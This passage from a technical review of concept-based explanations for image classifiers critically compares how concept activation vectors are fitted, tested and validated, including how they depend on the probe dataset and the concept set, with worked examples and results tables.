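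An ordinary probe can't distinguish uncertainty caused by a fuzzy concept from uncertainty caused by too little evidence. Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with olives. Only about 60% of people say that an olive is a fruit, even though they know what a fruit is. Somebody who sees an olive in a martini glass and hears that it is a "blicket" may also be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is a blicket, but only because one example isn't enough to learn what the word means. The method reports two numbers, one for how much evidence the probe has and one for how fuzzy the label is. For "fruit", it gave the olive a probability of 57% and a knowledge score of 2.3. For "blicket", the probability was 91% but the knowledge score was only 0.49, so the probabilities alone would have made the less reliable answer look more certain.

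A test with a larger image-text model shows how unstable a probe is when it has only a few examples. After one picture of a rabbit as a positive example, the probability that another rabbit shows the concept was 0.96. Adding a picture of a dog as a negative example lowered it to 0.60, and adding another picture of a rabbit as a second negative example lowered it to 0.37.

The result describes what the explained model represents and how well the analyst has measured it. As with any probe, it does not show whether the prediction uses the concept. To test this, an analyst could draw many probes from the distribution, use each probe's weight vector as a CAV and compute a TCAV score for each. The range of the scores would reflect the shortage of concept examples, which the usual repeated runs do not capture.

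### Tests that limit false findings

A radiologist who sees an importance score of 0.4 for "spiculation" (spikes around a lung nodule) and 0.3 for "size" may wonder whether the difference means anything. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, address this kind of question with hypothesis tests. Explanations are commonly compared with random ones. For concepts, the usual comparison is with randomly sampled concepts, according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025). Teneggi and Sulam instead define precisely what it means for a concept not to matter, and limit how often their test falsely indicates that one does.

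Their definitions use statistical independence. A concept is globally unimportant if its activation and the class score are independent across a population of pictures, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. This standard is demanding because sticks often appear in photographs of dogs, so "stick" may be related to the score for "dog" even if the classifier uses only tails and paws. Under a second definition, "stick" is unimportant if it adds no information about the score once the other concepts on the list are known. A third definition applies to a single picture. One fixes some of the picture's concept activations and draws many representations compatible with them. "Stick" is unimportant if also fixing its activation leaves the distribution of class scores unchanged.

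A concept can have zero sensitivity and still be statistically dependent on the class score. If a linear classifier's weight vector is perpendicular to the direction for "stick", moving the representation along that direction does not change the score, so the concept sensitivity is zero for every picture. The activation for "stick" can still correlate with the class score if sticks and tails tend to appear together. Teneggi and Sulam make this point formally. A concept can therefore pass their global test even if changing it alone has no effect on the score.

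The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the concept is unimportant. For the second definition, the tester replaces the real activation for "stick" with one drawn at random from the values that would be typical given the other concepts. If "stick" adds nothing, nobody can tell the real activations from the replacements by looking at the class scores. A bettor with a starting wealth of 1 stakes a fraction $v_t$ of it in round $t$ on being able to tell them apart, and receives a payoff $\kappa_t$ between −1 and 1:

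$$K_t = K_{t-1}\,(1 + v_t\kappa_t).$$

The test classifies a concept as important as soon as the bettor's wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. If the concept is unimportant, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches this threshold is at most $\alpha$. For a false positive rate of 5%, the bettor has to turn 1 into 20. This takes 14 rounds if the bettor always stakes half their wealth and the payoff is always 0.5, or 62 rounds if the payoff is always 0.1. Concepts with a stronger link to the prediction tend to reach the threshold sooner, so they can be ranked by how quickly they reach it, without a separate importance score.

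A 5% rate for each concept isn't enough when there are many concepts, because testing 20 irrelevant ones would produce one false finding on average. Teneggi and Sulam therefore also control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false findings among the concepts that the test identifies as important. *Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (2022) had applied the same idea to a search through candidate directions, by analogy with geneticists who screen thousands of genes for a link to a disease. Its guarantee required fresh samples for every direction, so searching many directions took many samples.

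These tests have two clear advantages over U-ACE. They come with a stated error rate, and they examine the explained model's own class scores without assuming that a weighted sum of concepts can approximate them. Teneggi and Sulam criticise methods that train a linear substitute because they explain the substitute rather than the original model, and the same criticism applies to U-ACE's regression. However, the guarantee for the second definition depends on knowing which activations are typical given the other concepts. Teneggi and Sulam have to estimate this from data, which is partly why they keep to lists of about 20 concepts.

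If the list contains near-duplicates such as "stripes" and "striped pattern", neither adds much information beyond the other, so the test may find both unimportant even when the classifier depends on stripes. One remedy is to test related concepts as a group first and then test within the groups that pass. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies hierarchical tests to concepts.

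A test result also doesn't show how large an effect is. With enough pictures, even a very weak link between a concept and the class score will make the bettor rich, just as 500 runs can make a TCAV score of 0.52 highly significant.

The guarantee does not cover the doubts from which Piratla and colleagues started. The test takes the concept's vector as given, whether it comes from a CAV or from CLIP's text network, and the error rate applies to statements about activations along that vector. If the vector for "stick" is partly a direction for grass, the test can correctly find that these activations matter to the score for "dog", even though the classifier may be responding to grass.

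## The view that the probe finds the wrong direction

Fitting a linear probe can produce a vector for "stick" that is partly a direction for grass, even when the sample is large and the labels are correct. The fit finds the weights that best separate the concept examples from the others, whereas TCAV needs the direction in which a representation moves when the concept appears. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Navigating Neural Space* that these two directions can differ however many examples the analyst collects.

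This view is correct about classifiers. Its proponents suggest using the difference of means instead, which is unaffected by features unrelated to the concept but includes features that tend to occur with it. Most concepts in ordinary photographs have such accompanying features, so the difference of means can replace one systematic error with another.

### How a good classifier can point the wrong way

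Let $c$ be 1 if a picture shows the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and let $d$ be the picture's brightness, which has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose the explained model's representation has two entries,

$$h_1 = c + d, \qquad h_2 = d.$$

Adding the concept to a picture raises $h_1$ by 1 and does not change $h_2$, so the concept's direction is $(1, 0)$. However, $h_1$ alone does not reliably show whether the concept is present, because a bright picture without it can have the same $h_1$ as a dark picture with it. Subtracting $h_2$ removes the brightness, since $h_1 - h_2 = c$. A classifier with weights $(1, -1)$ therefore makes no mistakes, but its weight vector is 45 degrees from the concept's direction.

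More examples don't bring the two directions together. They only make it clearer that $(1, -1)$ separates best. An analyst who uses this vector as a CAV can get the concept's effect on a class badly wrong:

| Class score | Gradient | Sensitivity along (1, 0) | Sensitivity along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_2$ | (0, 1) | 0 | −1 |
| $h_1 + h_2$ | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| $h_1 + 2h_2$ | (1, 2) | 1 | −1 |

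The first score does not depend on the concept, but the classifier's vector gives it a negative sensitivity. In the last row, the concept always raises the class score, and TCAV would return 0 instead of 1.

Pahde and colleagues call anything that plays the part of the brightness a *distractor*. The idea comes from brain imaging, where Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a classifier's weights reflect distractors as well as the signal. How far the weights turn depends on the other noise in the representation. If brightness has variance 1 and each entry also has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the best weights are proportional to

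$$\left(1,\; -\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}\right).$$

The error is 27 degrees for $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 6 degrees for $\sigma^2 = 9$, because subtracting a noisy second entry adds noise. Pahde and colleagues prove a version for distractors at any angle. The classifier finds the right direction only if the distractor is parallel or perpendicular to the concept's direction.

### Pattern-based CAVs

A probe predicts the label from the representation. Pahde and colleagues turn the regression around and predict the representation from the label. With label $t_j$ for example $x_j$, they look for the vector $v$ and offset $b$ that minimise

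$$\sum_j \big\| h(x_j) - t_j\,v - b \big\|^2.$$

Each entry of the representation gets its own simple regression, and the solution is

$$v = \frac{\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)\,\big(h(x_j) - \bar h\big)}{\sum_j (t_j - \bar t)^2}.$$

They call this vector a *pattern-based CAV*. With yes-or-no labels it is exactly the difference of means, so the method that Wenkmann and Garreau recommend for its low variance is also the one Pahde and colleagues recommend for its direction. The regression form also accepts graded labels, such as how strongly a picture shows the concept. In the example, brightness has the same average in both groups, so it cancels in the difference, leaving $(1, 0)$.

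A change of units gives another reason to prefer this vector for TCAV. Suppose the first entry of every representation becomes 1,000 times larger. The concept's effect on that entry grows by the same factor, and so does the difference of means. The gradient in that entry becomes 1,000 times smaller, so its product with the difference of means, which is the entry's contribution to the concept sensitivity, stays the same. In unpenalised logistic regression, the classifier's weight on that entry also becomes 1,000 times smaller. Its product with the gradient is then a million times smaller, although the model has not changed. Pahde and colleagues found that classifier-based CAVs came closer to the true direction when they rescaled the entries first, a step that analysts often skip.

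For computing the concept activation $v \cdot h(x)$, however, the argument favors classifier weights. Each weight shrinks as the corresponding entry of $h(x)$ grows, so their product is stable. This makes them suitable for detecting a concept in a picture, and Pahde and colleagues recommend them for this, for instance in post-hoc concept bottleneck models.

### Tests with planted concepts

Checking a CAV's direction requires knowing the true direction. Pahde and colleagues planted concepts in three datasets. They printed timestamps on 1% of the melanoma pictures in a collection of skin lesions and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. The third dataset consists of synthetic birds in ten classes, each defined by a single part, such as a beak or a wing, with the other parts chosen at random. They made pairs of pictures, one with the concept and one without, and took the difference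 between the two representations as the true direction.

On all three datasets and in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of means had a higher cosine similarity to the true direction than the support vector machine did. The support vector machine was better at separating pictures with and without the concept. Both results follow from the theory, and the first is partly built into the measure. The average difference between paired pictures is a difference of means, so a CAV computed from the same pairs would match the average true direction perfectly. Defining the true direction this way is reasonable, since it describes what happens in the network when someone adds a timestamp, but the support vector machine couldn't easily have scored higher under that definition.

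Model correction provides a more independent test. It fine-tunes a network with an added penalty on the squared concept sensitivity, so that the network learns to ignore whatever the CAV represents. If the CAV for "timestamp" points in the right direction, the corrected network should classify skin lesions well even when every picture has a timestamp. The table gives the accuracy on such pictures.

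| CAV used for the correction | VGG16 | ResNet50 | EfficientNet-B0 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 28% | 51% | 55% | 67% |
| Support vector machine | 36% | 68% | 65% | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 37% | 69% | 67% | 72% |
| Difference of means | 69% | 71% | 72% | 73% |

For VGG16 the difference is very large, and accuracy on pictures without timestamps falls by only two points. In the other networks logistic regression is at most five points behind, and the difference is statistically significant only for EfficientNet-B0. For sticking plasters next to the lesion, a real artefact in the same collection, all the CAVs gave nearly the same accuracy. How much the choice of fit matters therefore depends on the network and the concept.

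The synthetic birds allow a test of TCAV itself. A network can recognise each class only by its defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, the difference of means gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, while the classifiers' scores were closer to 0.5. In ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50, every method reached the maximum distance. Pahde and colleagues measured only the distance from 0.5, so they would also have counted a score of 0 as a success, although it would mean that a wing counts against the class it defines.

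### When the fitting methods agree

Wenkmann and Garreau report that different fitting methods produced very similar CAVs in their experiments and converged towards comparable estimates. If that held in general, the choice between a classifier and the difference of means would hardly matter.

With unlimited data it does not hold in general. If the two groups have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and the same covariance $\Sigma$, the least-squares classifier has weights proportional to

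$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$, which the difference of means lacks, subtracts the distractors when the spread is unequal. Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem leads to the same formula when the random examples are Gaussian and the penalty is negligible. In their limit, the vector must reweight the random examples so that their average matches that of the concept examples, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ times the difference of means does this. So as the number of random examples grows, logistic regression converges to a vector that can differ from the difference of means.

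With few examples the methods agree for a less reassuring reason. Return to the brightness example and add 100,000 further entries that contain nothing but noise with variance 0.001 each. Let $n$ be the total number of examples, half of them with the concept, and let the classifier be the shortest weight vector that fits every label exactly. In the first two entries its weights are then roughly proportional to

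$$\left(1,\; -\frac{n}{n+100}\right),$$

where 100 is the total variance of the added noise. With few examples, the classifier hardly cancels the brightness at all, because it can separate them by exploiting chance differences in the other entries. The following cosine similarities are approximate and ignore chance differences in brightness between the groups.

| Examples | Classifier and difference of means | Difference of means and true direction | Classifier and true direction |
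|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

With ten examples, the CAVs from the classifier and the difference of means are nearly identical and almost useless, because both consist mainly of the same noise from the same pictures. With more data, the difference of means approaches the true direction, while the classifier's cosine similarity to the true direction levels off at 0.71, an angle of 45 degrees. A strong penalty on the weights also pulls the classifier towards the difference of means, so the two CAVs need more data to separate.

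Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) observed the beginning of this separation in *Probing the Probes*. On average over 148 concepts, their classifier-based CAVs and differences of means were nearly identical with 10 training examples but noticeably different with 50. An analyst with a few dozen pictures and a wide layer can therefore expect Wenkmann and Garreau's observation to hold, but agreement between the two methods does not show that the direction is right.

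### A probe that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues focused on a more familiar check, the probe's accuracy on new pictures. They fitted logistic regressions to one of the last layers of ResNet50 for 148 kinds of object from Broden, including buildings, dogs and cars. They trained each probe on 50 pictures with the object and 50 without it, and all 148 training sets were perfectly separable. The probes averaged 81% accuracy on new pictures.

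The researchers then built a second probe for each concept without using any pictures of it. For "horse", they ran the first probe on pictures without horses until it had wrongly classified 50 of them as showing one. They used these false positives as the "concept" examples in a new dataset and fitted another probe to it. On average, the second probes were 74% accurate at telling pictures with the object from pictures without it.

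This is a serious problem for anyone who uses probe accuracy to decide whether to trust a CAV. A probe trained on horses and one trained on pictures that merely resemble them differ in accuracy by only seven percentage points. High accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the probe found the horse or the pasture, though very low accuracy is still a useful sign that a linear probe can't find the concept in that layer.

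The two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that ordinary CAVs owe much of their predictive power to *spurious correlations*, features that help to predict a concept without being necessary for it. The similarity is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The false positives are pictures that score high on the first CAV, so a probe trained to separate them from other pictures will tend to find the first CAV again. If representations follow a bell-shaped distribution, a least-squares probe with enough examples recovers it exactly. Even a perfect CAV for "horse" would therefore resemble the CAV trained on its false positives.

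Generated images somewhat support their conclusion. The researchers adjusted an image until its representation matched a CAV as closely as possible, and the image for "car" contained vegetation and road. When they removed the component that the CAV shared with its false-positive counterpart, the vegetation and road became much less prominent.

### Measures of alignment

If accuracy is not enough, an analyst needs other ways to measure *alignment*, or how well a CAV represents the intended concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three kinds of measure.

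- **Hard accuracy** is the probe's accuracy after random backgrounds without the concept have replaced the original ones. A probe that recognises horses by the pasture should now fail.
- **The segmentation score** divides the probe's positive evidence among the regions of the picture and gives the share that falls on the object.
- **Augmentation robustness** is based on how the representation moves when one flips the picture, removes its colour, adds noise or changes its background. It is 1 if the movement is perpendicular to the CAV and 0 if it is entirely along it.

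They compared ordinary probes with probes trained with outlines of the object, so that the evidence has to come from the right region. They also tried versions that ignore position by summing each feature over the whole picture. The table gives averages over five repetitions with 50 pictures in each class.

| CAV | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
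| Classifier | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 | 0.908 |
| Outlines | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Classifier, ignoring position | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 | 0.957 |
| Outlines, ignoring position | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 | 0.993 |

Changing the background lowers the ordinary probes' accuracy to close to 50%, which is chance. Some of this drop may occur because the pasted pictures look unnatural, which may cause errors in the network as well as the probe. But the probes fitted to outlines lose far less accuracy on the same pictures, so much of the drop must come from the ordinary probes' use of the background.

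The robustness figures are less informative than the other measures. In a space with 100,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given movement and would score about 0.997, better than any CAV in the table. High robustness is therefore no evidence that a CAV represents anything, though low robustness is still a warning. Segmentation scores depend on how much of the picture the object fills, so they are useful for comparing methods on the same pictures but not as absolute measures of quality.

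### Companions of the concept, and more data

On these photographs, the difference of means did slightly worse than the classifier on every measure in the table, whereas in Pahde and colleagues' tests it usually did better. The two studies differ in how closely the concept is tied to the rest of the picture, since a planted timestamp has little to do with its surroundings but horses tend to appear in pastures.

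Suppose $h_1$ registers horses, $h_2$ registers grass, and each has noise with variance 0.01. Grass appears in 90% of the pictures with a horse and in 10% of those without one. The concept's direction is $(1, 0)$, since adding a horse to a picture doesn't add grass. The difference of means is $(1, 0.8)$, because grass is more common in pictures with horses. The least-squares classifier puts most of its weight on $h_1$, the more reliable clue, so its direction is $(1, 0.08)$.

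| Other feature in the pictures | Error of the difference of means | Error of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, unrelated to the concept and present in both entries | 0° | 45° |
| Grass, which accompanies the concept and has its own entry | 39° | 5° |

These errors remain even with unlimited data, so neither method is right for every dataset. How the examples were collected helps decide between them. If the concept was added to otherwise similar pictures, or if the analyst matched the two groups carefully, the difference of means is the safer choice for TCAV. If the pictures were collected without such controls, a classifier with enough examples can discount features that tend to appear with the concept, although it may also subtract unrelated distractors.

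This account fits what Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found when they raised the number of training pictures on each side from 10 to 250. The classifier's accuracy kept improving, both on ordinary pictures and on those with random backgrounds, and the pictures made to match its CAVs showed fewer roads around cars and more eyes and snouts on dogs. The difference of means was accurate with few pictures, but with more it didn't improve, it became less robust, and the CAVs for different concepts grew more alike. A single horse on a beach among 99 on pastures hardly changes an average, but a classifier can adjust its boundary to accommodate it.

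More data therefore helps only if the dataset contains counterexamples and the estimator can use them. An analyst can add some, such as pictures of empty pastures, to the negative examples. In the calculation above, if grass is equally common in both groups, the difference of means is exactly $(1, 0)$.

### Other layers, neighbouring concepts and positions

Even if a fit handles distractors and companions correctly, it returns one direction for one layer, and a concept may not have a single direction that is valid throughout the network. *Explaining Explainability* examines three properties that make CAVs harder to interpret: they can be inconsistent across layers, entangled with other concepts and dependent on position.

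CAVs from two layers can't be compared by cosine similarity, because they belong to different spaces. One can instead move a representation along the earlier layer's CAV, let the network compute the later layer, and check whether the result has moved along the later layer's CAV. It may not have, because the same move in the earlier layer can have different effects on different pictures. For example, many networks replace negative values with zero between layers. Moving $(1, 1)$ by $(1, 0)$ then changes the next layer by $(1, 0)$, but moving $(-2, 1)$ by the same amount changes nothing.

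The choice of layer can also change a TCAV result. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed scores for the concept "dog" on all 1,000 ResNet50 classes. In their main layer, all the fitting methods gave scores of about 0.7 for the dog breeds and mostly near 0.5 for other classes. In several other late layers, the dog breeds didn't stand out, and adding training pictures helped little. Since probes tend to be more accurate in later layers, an analyst who picks the layer with the highest accuracy may pick one where the explanation fails.

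**Entanglement.** Analysts can test for entanglement by fitting CAVs for a range of concepts and comparing them. Among Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' classifier-based CAVs, "countertop" and "toilet" had a cosine similarity of 0.54, and "sky" and "toilet" had one of −0.37. Moving a representation towards "sky" thus moves it away from "toilet", presumably because the CAVs partly distinguish outdoor from indoor scenes. A positive TCAV score for "countertop" could then be due to toilets. *Explaining Explainability* reports that entanglement made some results uninterpretable for a melanoma classifier, and that the choice of negative examples substantially changed what a CAV meant. It also introduces Elements, a synthetic dataset with a known relationship between concepts and classes, so that analysts can compare an explanation with the right answer.

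However, a high similarity can be accurate. A network may use some of the same features for "sink" and "toilet" because both are white and shiny. To test whether shared features explain the similarity, an analyst can refit the CAV for "sink" on pictures that all contain a toilet, half with a sink and half without. If the similarity falls sharply, most of it came from sinks and toilets often appearing in the same pictures.

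A convolutional layer records each feature at many places in the picture. ResNet50's last layers record 2,048 features at 49 places, which explains the 100,352 entries. An ordinary CAV has a separate weight for each feature at each place, so a concept dataset with all the striped animals on the left can produce a CAV for stripes on the left. One can check for this by fitting CAVs to pictures with the concept on one side only and comparing the weights in the two halves. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that CAVs for "building" often relied on the upper corners of the picture, perhaps because those corners indicate an outdoor scene. Ignoring position made this much less common. It also improved both kinds of accuracy for the classifier and for the probes fitted to outlines (see the table of alignment measures).

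An analyst can make use of a CAV's dependence on position. *Explaining Explainability* uses CAVs for a concept in one part of the image to test whether a model responds to the concept the same way wherever it appears.

### Adversarial CAVs and concept regions

Two earlier proposals change the probe in other ways. Soni and colleagues introduced adversarial CAVs in 2020. Their method makes small changes to the concept examples to mislead the probe, then fits the probe to the changed examples. Wenkmann and Garreau describe the resulting vectors as more stable. This makes sense if the changes are made to the representations, because the worst change of length $\varepsilon$ lowers a linear probe's score by $\varepsilon\|v\|$, so training against it works much like a penalty on large weights. The penalty should also move the CAV towards the difference of means, which helps against brightness but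 hurts with grass.

A second version by Soni and colleagues makes the concept and non-concept directions perpendicular, much as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed the component shared with the false positives. This separates entangled vectors, but it can also remove features that really belong to both concepts.

Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions in 2022 for concepts that no flat boundary can separate from the rest. A support vector machine with a curved boundary marks out the part of the representation space where the concept lies. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the computing time for these regions grows with the square of the number of random examples, whereas for CAVs it grows in proportion to that number. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues expect non-linear probes to be harder to interpret and evaluate. A curved boundary can follow the shape of a concept that a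 flat one would cut through, but the probe is still fitted to whatever separates the two groups of pictures, and a more flexible probe can use the pasture to separate them at least as easily.

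## The view that the answer depends on the probe dataset and the concept set

A probe can use the pasture to find horses only because the images in the probe dataset show horses on pastures. Other images would give a different direction and would also change the results of any later step that runs the explained model on images. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore argue that a concept explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset.

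Concept-based explanations do depend on the probe dataset and the concept set, and for regression explanations this follows from the arithmetic. But much of this dependence is not noise. Two explanations of the same model can contradict each other and both be exact, because neither describes the model alone. The evidence about CAVs is harder to interpret, and the proposed rule against concepts that are hard to learn is too strict.

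### One classifier, two collections of pictures

The explained model was a ResNet18 trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained it once with ADE20K (19,733 pictures) and once with Pascal (10,103 pictures). Both belong to Broden and have labels for objects and their parts. One of their methods was the regression on labels that produced the bedroom explanation. These were the concepts with the largest weights:

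| Scene | Explained with ADE20K | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

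Pascal probably contains hardly any hockey arenas, so the toys and roads in the Pascal column probably describe the few odd pictures that the classifier put in that class, rather than how it recognises hockey arenas. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20K's, so a regression on ADE20K is unlikely to give "dog" a weight. Pascal's bedrooms tend to be close-ups of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

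They also tried Network Dissection, which labels single neurons. For each neuron and concept, it divides the area where the neuron responds strongly and the concept is present by the area where at least one of these is true. The concept with the highest ratio becomes the neuron's label. Of 123 neurons, 60 (69 according to an appendix) got very different labels from the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" on ADE20K and "horse" on Pascal.

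Perhaps such a neuron responds to both. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 neurons had an overlap above the usual threshold of 0.04 for both labels. But the overlap can't exceed the concept's share of the area where the neuron responds. If a neuron responds to every horse and every pool table, and horses make up 1% of that area in ADE20K, its overlap with "horse" is at most 0.01, which is below the threshold. Vocabulary also matters. Nine of the 69 neurons were labeled "bus" on Pascal, and all nine had zero overlap with "bus" on ADE20K, presumably because ADE20K uses the label "autobus" instead. Many of these neurons may respond to the same things in both datasets and get the label of whichever is more common in each.

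### Good probes with different directions

For each of 32 fairly common concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one CAV on ADE20K and one on Pascal. The probes worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. AUROC is the probability that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random picture without it. Yet the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. The highest value was 0.27, for "ceiling", and "rock" had −0.02. In a layer with 512 entries, the cosine similarity of unrelated directions typically differs from zero by about 0.04, so the two CAVs were only weakly related.

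A low cosine similarity does not prove that two probes detect different things. Suppose the first entry of a representation has variance 1, the second has variance 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Probes with weights $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have a cosine similarity of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of 0.83 because the second entry, where their weights differ, hardly varies.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a measure that takes this into account. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the representations in the test data, the *Mahalanobis cosine similarity* of two probes is

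$$\frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores. In experiments on a language model, it explained 98% of the variance in how well a probe from one dataset worked on another, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

Some of the CAV pairs from ADE20K and Pascal may therefore agree about most pictures. Ramaswamy and colleagues don't report how well a probe from one collection works on the other. They also don't report how similar two CAVs are when fitted to separate halves of the same collection, which would show how much of the difference between the ADE20K and Pascal CAVs is sampling noise. That noise could be large, since a concept that appears in 1% of Pascal's training pictures has only about 60 examples.

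However, agreement between the probes' scores does not ensure that their TCAV scores agree. The concept sensitivity depends on the gradient, which can be large in an entry where the activations hardly vary. If the gradient is $(0, 1)$, the two probes in the example give sensitivities of 3 and −3. Two analysts could therefore agree about which pictures show the concept and still get opposite TCAV scores.

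### Two exact answers

Suppose a model's score is 1 when a picture shows a road and 0 otherwise. The concept set includes "car" but not "road". The regression weight of "car" is then the difference in how often pictures with and without a car show a road:

$$w_{\text{car}} = P(\text{road} \mid \text{car}) - P(\text{road} \mid \text{no car}).$$

| Probe dataset | Pictures with a car that show a road | Pictures without a car that show a road | Weight of "car" |
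|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 0.6 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The two weights contain no noise, since the labels are perfect, there is no probe, and a million more pictures from each source would give the same 0.6 and 0. Both weights are also true in a sense. In dataset A, the score is 0.6 higher on average when a car is present, but this doesn't show that the model responds to cars.

TCAV scores can show the same discrepancy because they depend on the CAV. Suppose the representation has one entry for cars and one for roads, each 1 or 0. The difference of means for "car" is $(1, 0.6)$ in dataset A and $(1, 0)$ in dataset B. The gradient of the model's score is $(0, 1)$ everywhere, so every sensitivity is 0.6 with the CAV from A and 0 with the CAV from B. The TCAV score is therefore 1 with dataset A and 0 with dataset B, although the model is the same.

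Piratla and colleagues observed such a shift in their small network that sorts images of plain colours. By changing how often each colour appeared in the probe dataset, they could make "red" look more or less important than "green".

### Choosing the pictures

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. They suggest checking the resemblance by erasing the classifier's last layer and retraining it on the probe dataset to reproduce the original predictions. The retrained layer reproduced 63.7% of them on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20K. The figure was 89.3% for the bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues, tested on pictures from the bird dataset it was trained on.

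They call these figures strict upper bounds on how much of the model an explanation can account for. That claim is too strong, because the original last layer has the same form as the retrained one and reproduces every prediction. The retrained layer fell short because it had too little data to learn from. Pascal has fewer than 28 pictures per class for the 365 classes, even before some are set aside for testing. The check can still be used to rank candidate datasets, and it takes little compute and needs no concept labels.

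Matching the probe dataset to the training data makes sense for someone who wants to know what a model has learned. A hospital that runs a bought-in classifier wants to know how it works on the hospital's own patients, so it needs pictures of them. It is therefore generally best to report the population along with the explanation. For example, a weight of 0.6 for "car" should be reported with the set of street photographs it was estimated on, because it is not a property of the model alone. Reporting how often each concept occurs, alone and together with the others, would help readers judge where else the weight might apply. Repeating the estimate on a second probe dataset would show how much the weight can change.

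Few image collections have concept labels, and those that do can be uneven. *CoProNN* (2024) found that Broden's "striped" pictures are patches of tigers, fish and other animals, whereas its "dotted" and "chequered" pictures show clothing and materials or come from drawing software. A CAV that separates stripes from dots in these pictures may partly separate animals from fabric. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a review, suggests starting with a small dataset and adding inputs that plausibly involve concepts the model uses but the dataset lacks.

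### Choosing the concepts

Adding "road" to the concept set resolves the contradiction between datasets A and B, but only if the analyst fits both concepts together. "Road" then gets a weight of 1 and "car" a weight of 0 in both datasets. A separate regression on "car" would still return 0.6 and 0. Teneggi and Sulam's test serves the same purpose by checking whether a concept adds information once the others are known.

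The remedy works only if someone thinks of roads as a concept to test. As *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes, probing can identify only concepts that people have already defined precisely enough to label.

Even with a complete list of concepts, explanations can still differ between datasets. Suppose a model's score is 1 when a picture shows both a road and a car and 0 otherwise, and the two occur independently. The regression weight of "road" then equals the share of pictures with a car, so it is 0.9 in a dataset where 90% of the pictures have cars and 0.2 in one where 20% do. No single weight could be right for every dataset, because the effect of a road on this model depends on whether a car is present.

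A longer concept list isn't always better. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes neurons by weighted sums of concepts and measures how well the descriptions predict the neurons' activity. A selected list of 8,438 concepts gave a correlation of 0.377, compared with 0.356 for the 20,000 most common English words and 0.338 for 1,000 class names. The list of common words may contain more noise and lack some precise names. Long lists are also harder for people to use. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 71.7% of the concepts in a picture when given a list of eight, but 56.8% when given 32. The researchers recommend using fewer than 32. That limit applies to the concepts a reader sees, so an analyst can still fit hundreds together and show only those with the largest weights. Dropping "road" before the fit, however, would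 cause the earlier problem again.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Ramaswamy and colleagues would further restrict the list to concepts that are easier to learn than the class they explain. They fitted linear models to the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and measured how well these models detected each concept and class. They used normalised average precision, which is higher when the right pictures are ranked nearer the top and is adjusted for how common the concept or class is. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On the bird dataset, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species.

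They also examined individual explanations from Interpretable Basis Decomposition. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and its top five concepts all scored lower, from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". In each of ten randomly chosen scene classes, at least one of the top five concepts was harder to learn than the class. They argue that a model is unlikely to use toilets to recognise bathrooms unless toilets are easier to learn, and that an explanation can therefore be correct only if its concepts are easier to learn than the class.

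The comparison is uneven because the class figures come from a network trained end to end to recognise the classes, while the concept figures come from linear fits to fixed features, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples.

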